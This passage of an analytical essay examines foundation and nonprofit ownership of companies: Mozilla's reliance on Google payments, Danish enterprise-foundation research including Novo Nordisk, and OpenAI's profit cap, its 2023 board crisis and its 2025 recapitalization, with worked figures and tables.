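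In August 2026 Mozilla told the appeals court that a ban on Google's payments could force it out of the browser market. TechCentral.ie's *Mozilla says stricter antitrust measures against Google 'threaten Firefox'* (2026) reports that Mozilla took no side in the wider case. But MLex's *Mozilla says US court got it right against Google* (2026) quotes Mozilla as saying that Judge Mehta's remedies had "effectively redressed the competitive effects of Google's conduct". That claim goes well beyond asking for an exemption for small browsers. Mozilla may sincerely believe it, but an organisation that needs Google's payments can't easily be a neutral judge of whether Google should be allowed to make them.

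### Fewer users and repeated layoffs

At its peak, Firefox had about 32% of the American desktop browser market. Faster Than Normal's *The Deal That Built the Cathedral* puts its recent share of global browser use between 2.5% and 6%, depending on the method, down from nearly 30% in 2009. Mozilla reported more than 200 million monthly users worldwide in 2025, including 27 million in the United States. Google promoted Chrome heavily, and people moved to phones that came with a browser from Apple or Google, so Mozilla's mission is unlikely to be the main cause of the decline in share.

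Mozilla laid off about 70 people in January 2020 and about 250 more that August. The second round included the team working on Servo, an experimental browser engine whose technology had already improved Firefox. The corporation cut about 60 jobs in February 2024. That November the foundation laid off 30% of its staff and closed its advocacy division, which had campaigned for the mission directly.

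Critics have compared these cuts with executive pay. Baker received nearly $7 million in 2022, while Firefox was losing users. A charitable foundation owned the whole company, but that didn't prevent this, and there were no outside shareholders to complain. Baker stepped down as chief executive in February 2024. Chambers succeeded her and served until Enzor-DeMeo took over in December 2025.

### The AI strategy

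Enzor-DeMeo took over with a plan to turn Firefox into a "modern AI browser". Many users feared that Mozilla would force AI on them, and the company promised a way to switch it all off. In February 2026 it added a control that blocks Firefox's AI features, including future ones. Mozilla has more to lose than most companies if it ignores such fears, because many people use Firefox to avoid what other browsers do.

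Doing nothing about AI would also be risky for Mozilla, because Google will have fewer Firefox searches to pay for if people ask chatbots their questions instead. Mozilla has invested $30 million in Mozilla.ai, a company working on trustworthy AI, and supports software that runs open models on people's own computers. In Mozilla's annual report, its president, Mark Surman, presents this as a choice between AI that a few large companies control and something "open and decentralized".

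Mozilla still relies on other companies for much of its AI. Firefox's sidebar offers chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) reports that Mozilla uses frontier language models to find and fix security bugs. These uses may help Firefox's users, but they don't make Mozilla less dependent on large technology companies.

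### Does Google's money pay for independence?

Mozilla's best answer to its critics is Gecko, the browser engine that Firefox uses to turn a website's files into text, pictures and video on a screen. The other major engines are Apple's WebKit and Google's Chromium, which Microsoft also uses for Edge. Developers build their websites to work with the most popular engines, so if Gecko disappeared, Apple and Google would have much more control over how the web works.

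Mozilla maintains its own browser engine, Gecko, though it could save money by using Chromium, as Microsoft does. Maintaining Gecko is probably the most expensive thing Mozilla does for its mission. It also helps the business, since some people choose Firefox precisely because it doesn't use Chromium, and Mozilla's own analysis found that it would lose users and revenue without Gecko. Still, few companies of Mozilla's size would pay for an engine, and Google's money has allowed Mozilla to do so for two decades.

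Critics are still right that relying on Google's money is dangerous. gHacks argues that depending on one company has never been a wise business decision. The Mozilla Foundation's full ownership of the Mozilla Corporation doesn't remove that danger, since Google can influence Mozilla without a seat on its board. Mozilla points out that it has publicly criticised Google, including over Google's privacy labels for apps, which is good evidence that Google hasn't bought its silence. It is harder to know whether Mozilla has avoided decisions that might have upset Google more.

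Mozilla has some protection if Google's payments stop. Faster Than Normal puts its assets at more than $1.2 billion, enough to cover its 2023 expenses for over two years. Mozilla is also looking for other customers. In October 2026, its *Découvrez Firefox Enterprise* promoted a version of Firefox for institutions that want to rely less on a few large suppliers. Mozilla says its email program, Thunderbird, relies largely on donations and volunteers' code. But an email program costs far less to maintain than a browser engine, and donations on that scale would not replace Google's payments.

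AI companies could eventually give Mozilla a stronger bargaining position. Mozilla's *Defending an open web* notes that Google can no longer stop browsers from promoting rival search engines or AI services. Firefox added the AI company Perplexity as a search option in 2025. If an AI company offered to pay as much as Google, Mozilla would have two serious bidders, as it did in 2014.

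## What does research on foundation-owned companies show?

Mozilla is a single organisation, so it is hard to tell how much of its record is due to foundation ownership. Northern Europe has enough foundation-owned companies for researchers to compare them with ordinary ones. Denmark alone has about 1,400 foundations that hold a controlling stake in a business, known as enterprise foundations. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) cites an estimate that these foundations account for 5–10% of Danish economic activity and about half of the country's research and development.

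### How an enterprise foundation works

Typically, a founder gives a controlling block of shares to a foundation. The foundation's charter gives it the business purpose of owning and supporting the company, and usually a charitable purpose as well. Its board votes the shares, elects the company's directors and gives away the dividends. The foundation has no owners, so nobody can buy it, and the founder's heirs cannot sell the shares.

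Danish foundations used to neglect the charitable half of this arrangement. Eldar and Ørberg cite a 1982 government survey in which 64% of enterprise foundations had paid out nothing that year. A 1984 law tightened the rules, and foundations must now make reasonable distributions. The regulator can remove board members who don't comply. In one case, a company had distributed only 6% of its surplus, and half of that went to the foundation's stated purposes. The regulator told the foundation to use its influence as a shareholder to get the company to distribute more.

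European regulators can make a foundation collect and spend money, but they generally can't overrule its company's business decisions, such as what to sell.

### Novo Nordisk

The drug maker Novo Nordisk is the most valuable of these companies, and its value rests largely on patents. Each of its A shares carries ten times as many votes as a B share. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns all the A shares and some of the B shares through a holding company. This gives the foundation about 77% of the votes with about 28% of the capital.

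If A shares make up a fraction *a* of a company's capital, their fraction of the votes is

10a / (10a + (1 − a))

Novo Nordisk's A shares are about 24% of its capital, so they carry about 76% of the votes, and the foundation's B shares supply the rest of its votes. Under these voting rules, a foundation that held only A shares would need just over 9% of the capital for a majority of the votes. The company could also raise money without ending the foundation's majority. If Novo Nordisk doubled its number of shares by selling new B shares to outsiders, the foundation would own only 14% of the capital but would still have about 59% of the votes.

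The Novo Nordisk Foundation supports medical research, including hospital research on diabetes in Denmark. Its charter also requires it to provide a stable basis for Novo Nordisk's business, so keeping the company strong is part of the foundation's mission as well as a way to pay for the rest of it.

The foundation's control of Novo Nordisk mattered in the 1990s and 2000s, when drug companies were merging and Novo Nordisk was losing ground in diabetes. The company's managers considered deals with several larger companies, but the foundation's board refused to give up control without clear evidence that a sale would leave the foundation much better off. The company instead kept working on GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone that lowers blood sugar and appetite. This work eventually led to Ozempic and Wegovy.

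Eldar and Ørberg present this as a success for patient ownership, and note that Roche and Eli Lilly had abandoned similar projects because of side effects. However, Eli Lilly, which is investor-owned, later developed a GLP-1 drug that overtook Novo Nordisk's. Foundation ownership may have helped Novo Nordisk persist, but it wasn't necessary for success with this kind of drug.

The foundation used its votes forcefully in 2025. Novo Nordisk's share price had fallen sharply as Lilly took the lead in weight-loss drugs, and in May the company announced that its chief executive would leave. In October the chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors said they would leave too, because they disagreed with the foundation about how quickly to change the board's membership. In November a shareholders' meeting elected the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of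 the company, to replace Lund.

The foundation held less than a third of the capital, yet it had enough control to replace most of the directors whom shareholders had elected. But it did this to make the company more competitive, which the other shareholders also wanted, even if some disliked the method. Trying to withdraw a profitable drug would have been a much harder test of the foundation's control.

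### Do foundation-owned companies last longer?

Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, compared 394 Danish foundation-owned companies with about 50,000 other Danish companies a year, from 2003 to 2012. They left out financial firms and very small firms. Foundation-owned companies tend to be much larger than others, so the study also compared them separately with large firms and with firms in which a family held at least 5%.

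| Measure | Foundation-owned | Other companies | Did the difference hold against family firms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving past 40 years | 30% | 10% | Yes |
| Closure rate, including some mergers | 1.5% | 2.8% | No |
| Equity as a share of assets | 52% | 42% | Yes, but smaller |
| Index of long-term behaviour (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.46 | Yes, by about 0.01 |

The most convincing finding is that foundation-owned companies borrow less. After adjusting for size, industry and profits, their equity ratio was still 11 percentage points higher than that of all other companies and 6 points higher than that of family firms. Less debt makes it easier for a company to survive a bad year or wait for a slow project.

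The evidence for longer time horizons is weaker. The index combines nine measures of financing, investment and employment, and the foundation-owned companies' lead came mainly from financing. They did no better than family firms on investment and no better than any other type of company on employment. The data on research spending were also poor for unlisted companies, and research is where a long time horizon should matter most to an owner of patents.

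Thomsen and colleagues adjusted for the number of managers and found that foundation-owned companies generally had lower manager turnover than other companies. But these patient owners did not tolerate poor results, and their companies were more likely than family firms to part with managers after making a loss, perhaps because families are reluctant to dismiss their own members.

The survival figures look dramatic, but they need care. Thomsen and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier method, which multiplies together the chances of surviving each successive year of a company's life:

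S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

Here *n* is the number of companies observed at a given age and *d* is the number that close at that age. The method can account for companies still operating when the study ends, but it doesn't show why one group lasts longer.

Selection is an alternative explanation. A founder usually gives a foundation a company that already exists and is worth preserving. Suppose every company, whoever owns it, has a 3% chance of closing each year. A new company then has about a 30% chance of reaching its fortieth birthday. A company that its founder gives to a foundation at age 25 has to survive only 15 more years, so its chance is about 63%. In this example, foundation-owned companies would be more likely to reach 40 even though foundation ownership has no effect on survival.

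Thomsen and colleagues accept that the histories of these companies explain part of the gap. Their other comparisons adjust for size, industry and recent profits, but they can't adjust for everything a founder knows about a company. A better test would follow companies of the same age and quality, comparing those whose founders chose a foundation with those whose founders chose heirs or a sale. Even that would be imperfect, because founders who choose a foundation may run their companies differently beforehand.

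In a *Corrigendum* (2019), Thomsen and colleagues added that Copenhagen Business School and nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had funded their project. The funding doesn't make the results wrong, and some of them are unflattering, such as the lack of a clear advantage over family firms on closures. Independent replication would still be useful, particularly as Thomsen and Kavadis (2022), in *Enterprise Foundations*, describe the literature as limited, though growing.

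### Profits and distance from managers

Foundation ownership doesn't seem to hurt profits. Thomsen (1996), in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, looked at the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992 and found that the foundation-owned ones performed slightly better than the rest. Hwang and Lund cite later work by Thomsen and Hansmann that found foundation-owned companies did about as well as investor-owned ones. Economists had reason to expect worse results, because nobody on a foundation's board gets richer when the company does well, and the foundation has most of its money in one place.

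German evidence suggests that foundation ownership may change how a company operates. *Foundation owned firms* (Draheim and Franke, 2017) compared German foundation-owned companies with family firms and found that the foundation-owned companies used more labour than similar firms. One possible reason is that employees have more influence when no owners are waiting for profits. The extra labour could reflect loyalty to staff or overstaffing.

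In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2018), Hansmann and Thomsen tried to explain why some foundations govern their companies better than others. They used a combined measure of how separate the foundation's board is from the company's management, which they call "managerial distance". An early version of the research used data on 121 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008, according to the Tinbergen Institute's *ACLE Law & Economics Seminars Amsterdam* (2012).

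Companies with more distance from their foundations performed better. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that distance turns the foundation's board into "virtual owners". The board sees information and decisions in roughly the same form as profit-seeking outside investors would, so it judges the company in a similar way. The link between distance and performance is only an association, and successful companies may be more likely to adopt a formal structure. If distance does improve performance, Novo Nordisk took a risk in 2025 when it appointed the foundation's chair as chair of the company too.

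Foundations that own companies seem to get the best financial results when they behave like investors. That suits a foundation that wants money for medical research, but the finding is awkward for anyone who hopes that foundation ownership will make a company put its mission first. A foundation that may need to stop a product has to know a lot about the company's work and be willing to reach a different conclusion from an investor.

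### Income or purpose?

Eldar and Ørberg distinguish owning a company for income from owning it to pursue a social aim, and they argue that researchers often confuse the two. Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and Rolex mainly earn money for their foundations. In the United States, Greyston Bakery hires people without interviews or background checks, and its nonprofit parent owns it to provide those jobs.

The research also explains why a charity might keep a company, rather than sell it and diversify in the way the Howard Hughes Medical Institute did. A fund that holds many companies still loses value when the whole market falls, which is when donations tend to fall too. A foundation that controls a maker of insulin or beer can usually count on steady sales, and it can vote for a dividend when it needs cash. Novo Nordisk raised its dividend for 2024 even though its share price had dropped.

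The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, owned the drug company Wellcome plc but struggled to reconcile the company's need for investment with its own need for money to give away. It sold its remaining shares to Glaxo in 1995 and became one of Europe's richest charities. Novo Nordisk's foundation also prospered, but by refusing to sell, so the two cases don't show which policy is better.

The two kinds of company also carry different risks. A company that a foundation owns for income may hoard its profits, as many Danish ones did before 1984, but a regulator can see this in the accounts. A company that is meant to carry out the foundation's purpose directly may quietly stop doing so, which is much harder to detect. Eldar and Ørberg suggest certifying companies that serve an identifiable group, such as low-income borrowers. They doubt certification would work for the responsible development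 of AI, because there is no agreed way to measure it, and they recommend disclosure and an active regulator.

Eldar and Ørberg's main argument is that independence from investors matters more than independence from founders and donors. A donor with no shares in the company usually wants the mission to succeed, while an investor wants a return and can press for it through gifts to the nonprofit and the company's need for capital. They would therefore require nonprofits to disclose the outside investors in their companies and bar anyone with a financial stake in the company from the nonprofit's board. They say no country currently has either rule.

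This rule is sensible but addresses only some of the commercial pressure. Eldar and Ørberg concede, using OpenAI as their example, that an independent board may still give in to an investor the company needs. The rule would also not cover a customer like Google, on which Mozilla depends.

### Can a purpose replace shareholders?

Hwang and Lund are more optimistic. Hansmann's standard account of nonprofits is that customers trust them when quality is hard to judge, as in a hospital or nursing home. Hwang and Lund point out that this can't explain a foundation-owned brewery, since customers can judge beer by tasting it. They argue that a sincere purpose can partly substitute for shareholders. It gives managers a goal and motivates employees, who may accept lower pay. It also gives employees and donors a reason to object when managers depart from it.

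They add two financial advantages. A nonprofit has no shareholders to pay, so it can put its surplus back into its work. It also can't be taken over, which lets managers plan further ahead. They cite research on American hospitals, which found that 0.9% of for-profit hospitals closed each year and that the rate for nonprofits was 0.7 percentage points lower.

The argument fits a nonprofit hospital better than it fits Novo Nordisk. Hwang and Lund describe that company as wholly owned by its foundation, but outsiders own about 72% of its capital and collect dividends on it. Hwang and Lund accept that businesses needing a lot of capital will usually have to bring in shareholders, and that this can weaken the purpose. Eldar and Ørberg also object that foundations like Carlsberg's don't use the business to express a purpose. Carlsberg's foundation has controlled the brewer since 1876 and spends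 the proceeds on science and the arts, which doesn't give the company a reason to brew differently from Heineken.

Hwang and Lund also disagree with Eldar and Ørberg about who protects a mission. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, almost all the staff threatened to leave unless he returned. Hwang and Lund think the employees corrected a board that had misjudged the mission, while Eldar and Ørberg think the board lost because of Microsoft's money. Both explanations can be partly true, because employees may believe in the mission and also have equity at stake.

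Hwang and Lund's comparison with Amazon is more persuasive. In 2018 more than 450 Amazon employees asked the company to stop selling facial recognition software to the police, and Amazon refused. Employees who object on principle probably have a better chance where the organisation's charter supports them, but they can enforce a safety mission only if they are willing to slow the company down.

### Why American private foundations rarely control companies

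The 20% limit on American private foundations' business holdings would rule out a stake like the Novo Nordisk Foundation's. Congress imposed it in 1969, after a Treasury report described donors who used foundations to keep control of family companies while charities received little. Congress also required private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year.

Congress created one of the two main exceptions with Newman's Own in mind, a food company that gives its profits to charity. It lets a private foundation own a business if the foundation owns all of it and receives all its net operating income. The foundation's main donors and their families must not control both organisations. These conditions keep out investors, but they also prevent the business from selling shares or keeping much of its profit to grow, so an AI developer could hardly operate this way.

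The other exception covers program-related investments, which a foundation makes mainly to advance its charitable purpose. A low-interest loan to a small business in a poor area is a typical example. The foundation has to check the recipient beforehand and monitor how it uses the money. Eldar and Ørberg know of no private foundation that has gained control of a company this way.

The limit does not apply to public charities, which include hospitals, universities and charities that raise money from many sources. Congress thought such organisations were less likely to serve one donor's private interests. The Hershey Trust is also exempt, because it counts as an organisation that supports a school. OpenAI's nonprofit avoided private foundation status by raising money from a range of funders, so it could control a company and bring in outside investors.

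Somewhat oddly, the law strictly limits a foundation with one donor, even if that donor cares only about the mission, but lets a public charity share ownership of its company with investors who may want something different.

### Would a foundation hold a product back?

Some of this research is encouraging for a safety mission. A promise to be careful with a technology may need to last for decades, and foundations are unusually stable owners. Heirs can't sell the company, and a hostile bidder can't buy control. Companies with less debt can also more easily afford to delay a product.

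But the studies measure survival, profits and borrowing, and rarely examine whether a foundation gave up a profitable product. Most of these foundations aim mainly to preserve the company, so its survival fulfils their mission but isn't evidence that they gave up profit for it. Thomsen and colleagues also excluded foundations whose business concerns came second to charitable ones. This made sense for their question, but those foundations would be the most likely to put a mission ahead of the company.

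The closest evidence concerns ordinary standards of conduct. Eldar and Ørberg cite a 2025 study by Schröder and Thomsen in which foundation-controlled companies tended to have high ESG scores, which rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Eldar and Ørberg doubt that these scores measure much. They find no clear sign that foundation-controlled IKEA and Carlsberg treat workers or the environment better than Target and Heineken do, though comparing four companies can't prove much.

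Two foundation-owned companies have safety as their purpose. DNV in Norway and Lloyd's Register in Britain inspect and certify ships and industrial equipment, and foundations hold all the votes in both. To do this properly, they must sometimes refuse a certificate to a paying customer, and neither has outside investors who would object to the lost fee. This conflict between safety and revenue is closer to an AI developer's problem than anything at Novo Nordisk.

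Still, customers pay a certifier partly for its reputation for strictness, so many refusals probably help the business in the long run. Each refusal also costs the certifier only one fee, whereas an AI company that withholds its best model may lose much of its income to a competitor. Researchers could learn more by collecting cases in which a foundation blocked a sale or product and estimating how much money each decision cost. Until they do, the Danish research is good evidence that a foundation will keep its company alive, but only weak evidence that it will turn down a lot of money for safety.

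## Why did OpenAI's profit cap not last?

Novo Nordisk's outside shareholders can earn unlimited returns. OpenAI, which also had a nonprofit in control, limited its investors' returns from 2019 to a set multiple of what they had put in, and the nonprofit would own everything beyond that. OpenAI dropped the limit in October 2025, while it was still losing money.

### A laboratory with no shareholders

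OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to "build value for everyone rather than shareholders" and to share any patents with the world. Its donors, who included Elon Musk, had committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that over the next few years.

OpenAI made firmer promises in its legal documents. Its certificate of incorporation, attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) with California's charity registry, commits it to funding AI research and technology that will benefit the public. The certificate also rules out "the private gain of any person" and irrevocably dedicates OpenAI's property to charitable purposes. According to AP's *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI also told the tax authorities in 2016 that it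 intended to keep ownership of any intellectual property it developed.

OpenAI ran short of money almost at once. Experiments with the computer game Dota 2 persuaded the founders that AI systems would keep improving with more computing power. By 2018 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever thought they would need about $10 billion to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to a court filing by OpenAI (2025). Musk, who had promised to cover whatever other donors didn't, left the board in February 2018 after his co-founders refused to give him control. He had contributed $38 million, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

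OpenAI's lawyers wrote that history for a lawsuit against Musk, so it favors their client. But the costs were real. In a 2017 email, among court documents reviewed by GeekWire, a Microsoft executive said OpenAI's request for computing power was so expensive that it was "a non-starter". A laboratory that relied on donations had little hope of raising $10 billion.

### The 2019 company

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which could sell stakes to investors and give them to staff. The nonprofit's board controlled it. The nonprofit moved some of its assets into the subsidiary in return for a capped stake and the right to all profits above everyone's caps. OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that an independent valuation had set a fair price for the assets.

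OpenAI (2019) described several protections for the mission:

- The subsidiary's main legal duty was to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles, and investors signed agreements accepting that this duty came first "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".
- Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the subsidiary.
- Directors with stakes could not vote where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including on payouts.
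- Each investor's return had a cap, which OpenAI negotiated in advance.

OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. In an example TechCrunch gave at the time, an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have earned $1.5 billion, the remaining $500 million would go to the nonprofit.

The profit cap was very high. In July 2019, when Microsoft was about to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told colleagues that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies. She was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". Musk, whose lawsuit over the changes failed in May 2026, made a similar point in court. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that with a "super high" cap OpenAI was "really a for-profit".

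The 100-fold figure applied only to the first round. Microsoft was not part of that round, and Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collects the public statements, quotes Altman describing the cap in 2021 as "single digits now". A cap that low can matter a great deal. If an investor with an eightfold cap bought in at OpenAI's October 2024 value of $157 billion, the cap would take effect once the company was worth about $1.3 trillion, ignoring later share issues, and AI investors were hoping for more than that.

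The 2019 agreement also gave Microsoft a veto over changes to OpenAI's structure, which the public announcement didn't mention. GeekWire reports that investors had to approve "Major Decisions", including these changes, with votes in proportion to the money they had contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary's work from the start, but it could not reorganise the subsidiary without Microsoft's consent.

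### Who would be paid first

The nonprofit was last in line. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, described the order of payment after Microsoft agreed to raise its total investment to $13 billion, based on documents that Fortune had seen:

1. The first investors would get back the money they had put in.
2. Microsoft would take 75% of profits until it had recovered its $13 billion.
3. Microsoft would then take 49% until it had made a profit of $92 billion. Other investors and employees would also take 49%, until they had received about $150 billion.
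4. As each group reached its limit, its share would pass to the nonprofit.

Fortune (2023), citing the news site Semafor, reported that the nonprofit would get the remaining 2% in the meantime.

Microsoft's limit was $92 billion, about seven times its $13 billion investment, on top of getting the investment back. It would still have taken a long time to reach. Microsoft would have recovered its investment after OpenAI earned about $17 billion in profits, and reached its limit after another $188 billion. By then, the nonprofit would have received less than $4 billion of the roughly $205 billion total. It would then have collected 51% of profits until the other investors and employees reached their limit, after roughly another $118 billion. The nonprofit would have received all further profits only after OpenAI had earned about $323 billion in total.

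OpenAI was nowhere near this. Kahn reports that it expected revenue of just under $30 million in 2022 and a loss of $544.5 million. The nonprofit's right to the profits above the caps would therefore probably pay nothing for many years. But if OpenAI succeeded on the scale its founders talked about, that right would be worth more than all other claims on the company combined.

### Raising the cap by 20% a year

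The limits may have been less fixed than they looked. In January 2023, The Decoder (2023) summarised a report by The Information that OpenAI would let investors' maximum payouts rise by 20% a year. The Economist reported something similar that year, and the increases were to start in 2025. The forum post on the cap notes that OpenAI had never acknowledged the change, so the evidence for it comes from press reports.

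If the reports are right, the cap on a first-round investment after *n* increases would be

100 × 1.2ⁿ

After ten years, the limit would be about 619 times the original investment. An investor who put in $10 million could then receive up to $6.2 billion instead of $1 billion. The limit would double roughly every four years and exceed 3,800 times the investment after twenty.

Some increase in the cap is arguably justified, because a dollar in 2040 is worth much less to an investor than a dollar in 2025, so a fixed cap becomes harsher the longer OpenAI takes to make a profit. But 20% a year is a very good return on almost any investment. A cap that grows this fast mostly delays investors' gains, because an investor who had already reached it could keep earning 20% a year on that amount indefinitely, and the nonprofit would receive only what was left.

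The increases in the cap probably made little practical difference, because OpenAI replaced the whole arrangement in the same year they were due to begin. They still matter for judging what the nonprofit gave up.

### Five days in November 2023

The cap limited profits, but control of OpenAI depended on the nonprofit's board. On Friday 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as a director. The four directors who made the decision were Sutskever, Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo.

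OpenAI's directors had the legal right to remove Altman. Under the bylaws that OpenAI filed in 2017, they could remove one another with or without cause. No investor had a board seat, and Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before Altman did. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave few details.

Later testimony gave more detail. Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. McCauley and Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Altman replied that ChatGPT was a research preview of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. McCauley testified that she increasingly doubted whether the board was really overseeing the for-profit side, just as the stakes for AI safety were rising,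 The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports.

After the board dismissed Altman, it couldn't make the rest of the staff stay. About 90% of them signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary for them to join. The company estimated that it would cost roughly $25 billion to take on the team and match their pay and the equity they were due. On Sunday its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and his colleagues.

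Many employees also had money at stake that week, because OpenAI was arranging a sale that would let them cash out some of their equity. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* quotes a former employee who signed the letter as saying that "people had millions of dollars on the line, myself included". The same person said many colleagues didn't trust Altman but thought the company would die without him. OpenAI's lawyers insist there is no evidence that staff acted for money. The sale probably had some influence on them, though a single anonymous account can't establish the motives of several hundred people.

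Altman returned after five days. Before the new board was agreed on, he asked Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, about possible directors. Scott answered one suggestion with "Strong strong no." Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. According to the summary, the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

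If that is right, November 2023 tested whether the nonprofit could replace the person running its company. It was not a direct conflict between safety and profit, since no dangerous product was waiting for release and the board never asked investors to give up a particular sum for the mission. But a board that can't replace its chief executive will struggle to overrule him on anything expensive. Altman has said much the same. California Insider quotes him as saying that the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure.

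The directors weakened their own position by giving Mira Murati, their choice as interim chief executive, less than a day to prepare, and by never fully explaining their decision to the staff. A better-prepared board might have kept more employees on its side, but OpenAI's value would still have depended on people who could leave, and a rich company was offering to employ them all.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

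According to Fortune (2025), investors told Altman after the crisis that they never again wanted the nonprofit's board to be able to endanger their investment. By September 2024 he was planning to take control away from the nonprofit, and on 27 December Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had publicly confirmed the plan.

Under the December plan, a public benefit corporation (PBC) would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and hire staff to work on health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) estimates that the nonprofit would have held between 9% and 19% of the company, based on press reports of a stake worth about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain campaigns against the restructuring, and its organisers include a former OpenAI employee.

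In April 2025 the Not For Private Gain campaign asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. *An Open Letter* argued that OpenAI's mission was to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, not to build AGI, and that giving up control would threaten that mission. A coalition of California charities and unions sent a separate petition.

On 5 May, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI changed course and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. *What OpenAI's Governance Reversal Means* (Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati) described the reversal as a way to avoid a long conflict with Delaware, whose attorney general implied that she had played a part in the decision.

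When OpenAI reversed course, it dropped the profit cap. Mint quotes the company as saying that a capped-profit structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many AGI companies. Everyone would now hold ordinary stock.

Competition is a weak reason for the nonprofit to agree to remove the cap. The cap was meant for a future in which one company made extraordinary profits. If competition has made that future unlikely, investors lose little by keeping the cap, and the nonprofit should not have to give up much for its removal. But competition also lets an investor who dislikes the cap put money into a rival that doesn't have one.

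### What the funders required

By then OpenAI had accepted money on the condition that it restructure. At the time of the May announcement, Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* reported that investors in the last two funding rounds could reclaim as much as $26.6 billion if OpenAI missed its deadlines for ending nonprofit control. Obsolete's later article reported that the Japanese investment company SoftBank could take back $10 billion of the $30 billion it had invested. SoftBank didn't seem troubled by the reversal, and its finance chief said that from the company's point of view "nothing has really changed".

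That remark suggests that SoftBank cared more about getting ordinary shares than about who appointed the directors. It may also have thought, after 2023, that the nonprofit's control was not worth worrying about.

Microsoft could still veto changes to the structure, so it also had to agree. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, initially valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. A low figure probably suited Microsoft, because the capped claims came first and would take up a larger share of a less valuable company.

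### The exchange

The recapitalization closed on 28 October 2025. Every capped interest became ordinary shares in a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received 27%, and employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The attorneys general allowed the exchange on conditions that mainly concern control and safety.

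The foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share value rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. OpenAI calls the extra shares "significant" but has not announced how many there are.

A simplified comparison shows what the nonprofit exchanged. Let V be the total value that OpenAI eventually produces for everyone with a financial claim on it, and C the total of all the capped claims. Ignoring its 2%, the nonprofit used to get nothing until V exceeded C, and V − C after that. It now gets 0.26V. The two are equal when

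V − C = 0.26V, so V = C / 0.74 ≈ 1.35C

Below that point the new terms pay the nonprofit more, and above it the old ones do. The limits that Kahn reported in 2023 add up to about $255 billion, including the return of Microsoft's $13 billion. With that figure for C, the nonprofit would receive the following amounts:

| Total value (V) | Old terms (V − C) | New terms (0.26V) |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
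| $345 billion | $90 billion | $90 billion |
| $500 billion | $245 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $745 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

At OpenAI's 2025 valuation of $500 billion, the old terms look almost twice as good for the nonprofit as the new ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company, and the table gives his argument some support.

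But the true figure for C in 2025 was certainly different, because investors who joined after January 2023 had claims of their own. If all the limits had also risen by 20% a year for ten years, $255 billion would have become about $1.6 trillion, and the old terms would have paid more only above $2.1 trillion. OpenAI has never published the total.

The comparison also leaves out time and risk. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would have waited years for money that might never come, while shares have a value today and the foundation can sell some to pay for grants. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation made a similar choice when it sold its royalties. But new funding rounds can dilute the foundation's 26% stake. One large round cut Microsoft's stake from 32.5% in its preliminary agreement to 27% by closing. The warrant could make up some of the difference at very high valuations, but outsiders can't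 tell how much. At a $5 trillion valuation, the warrant would have to be worth more than $3 trillion to match the old terms in the table.

### Did OpenAI need ordinary shares?

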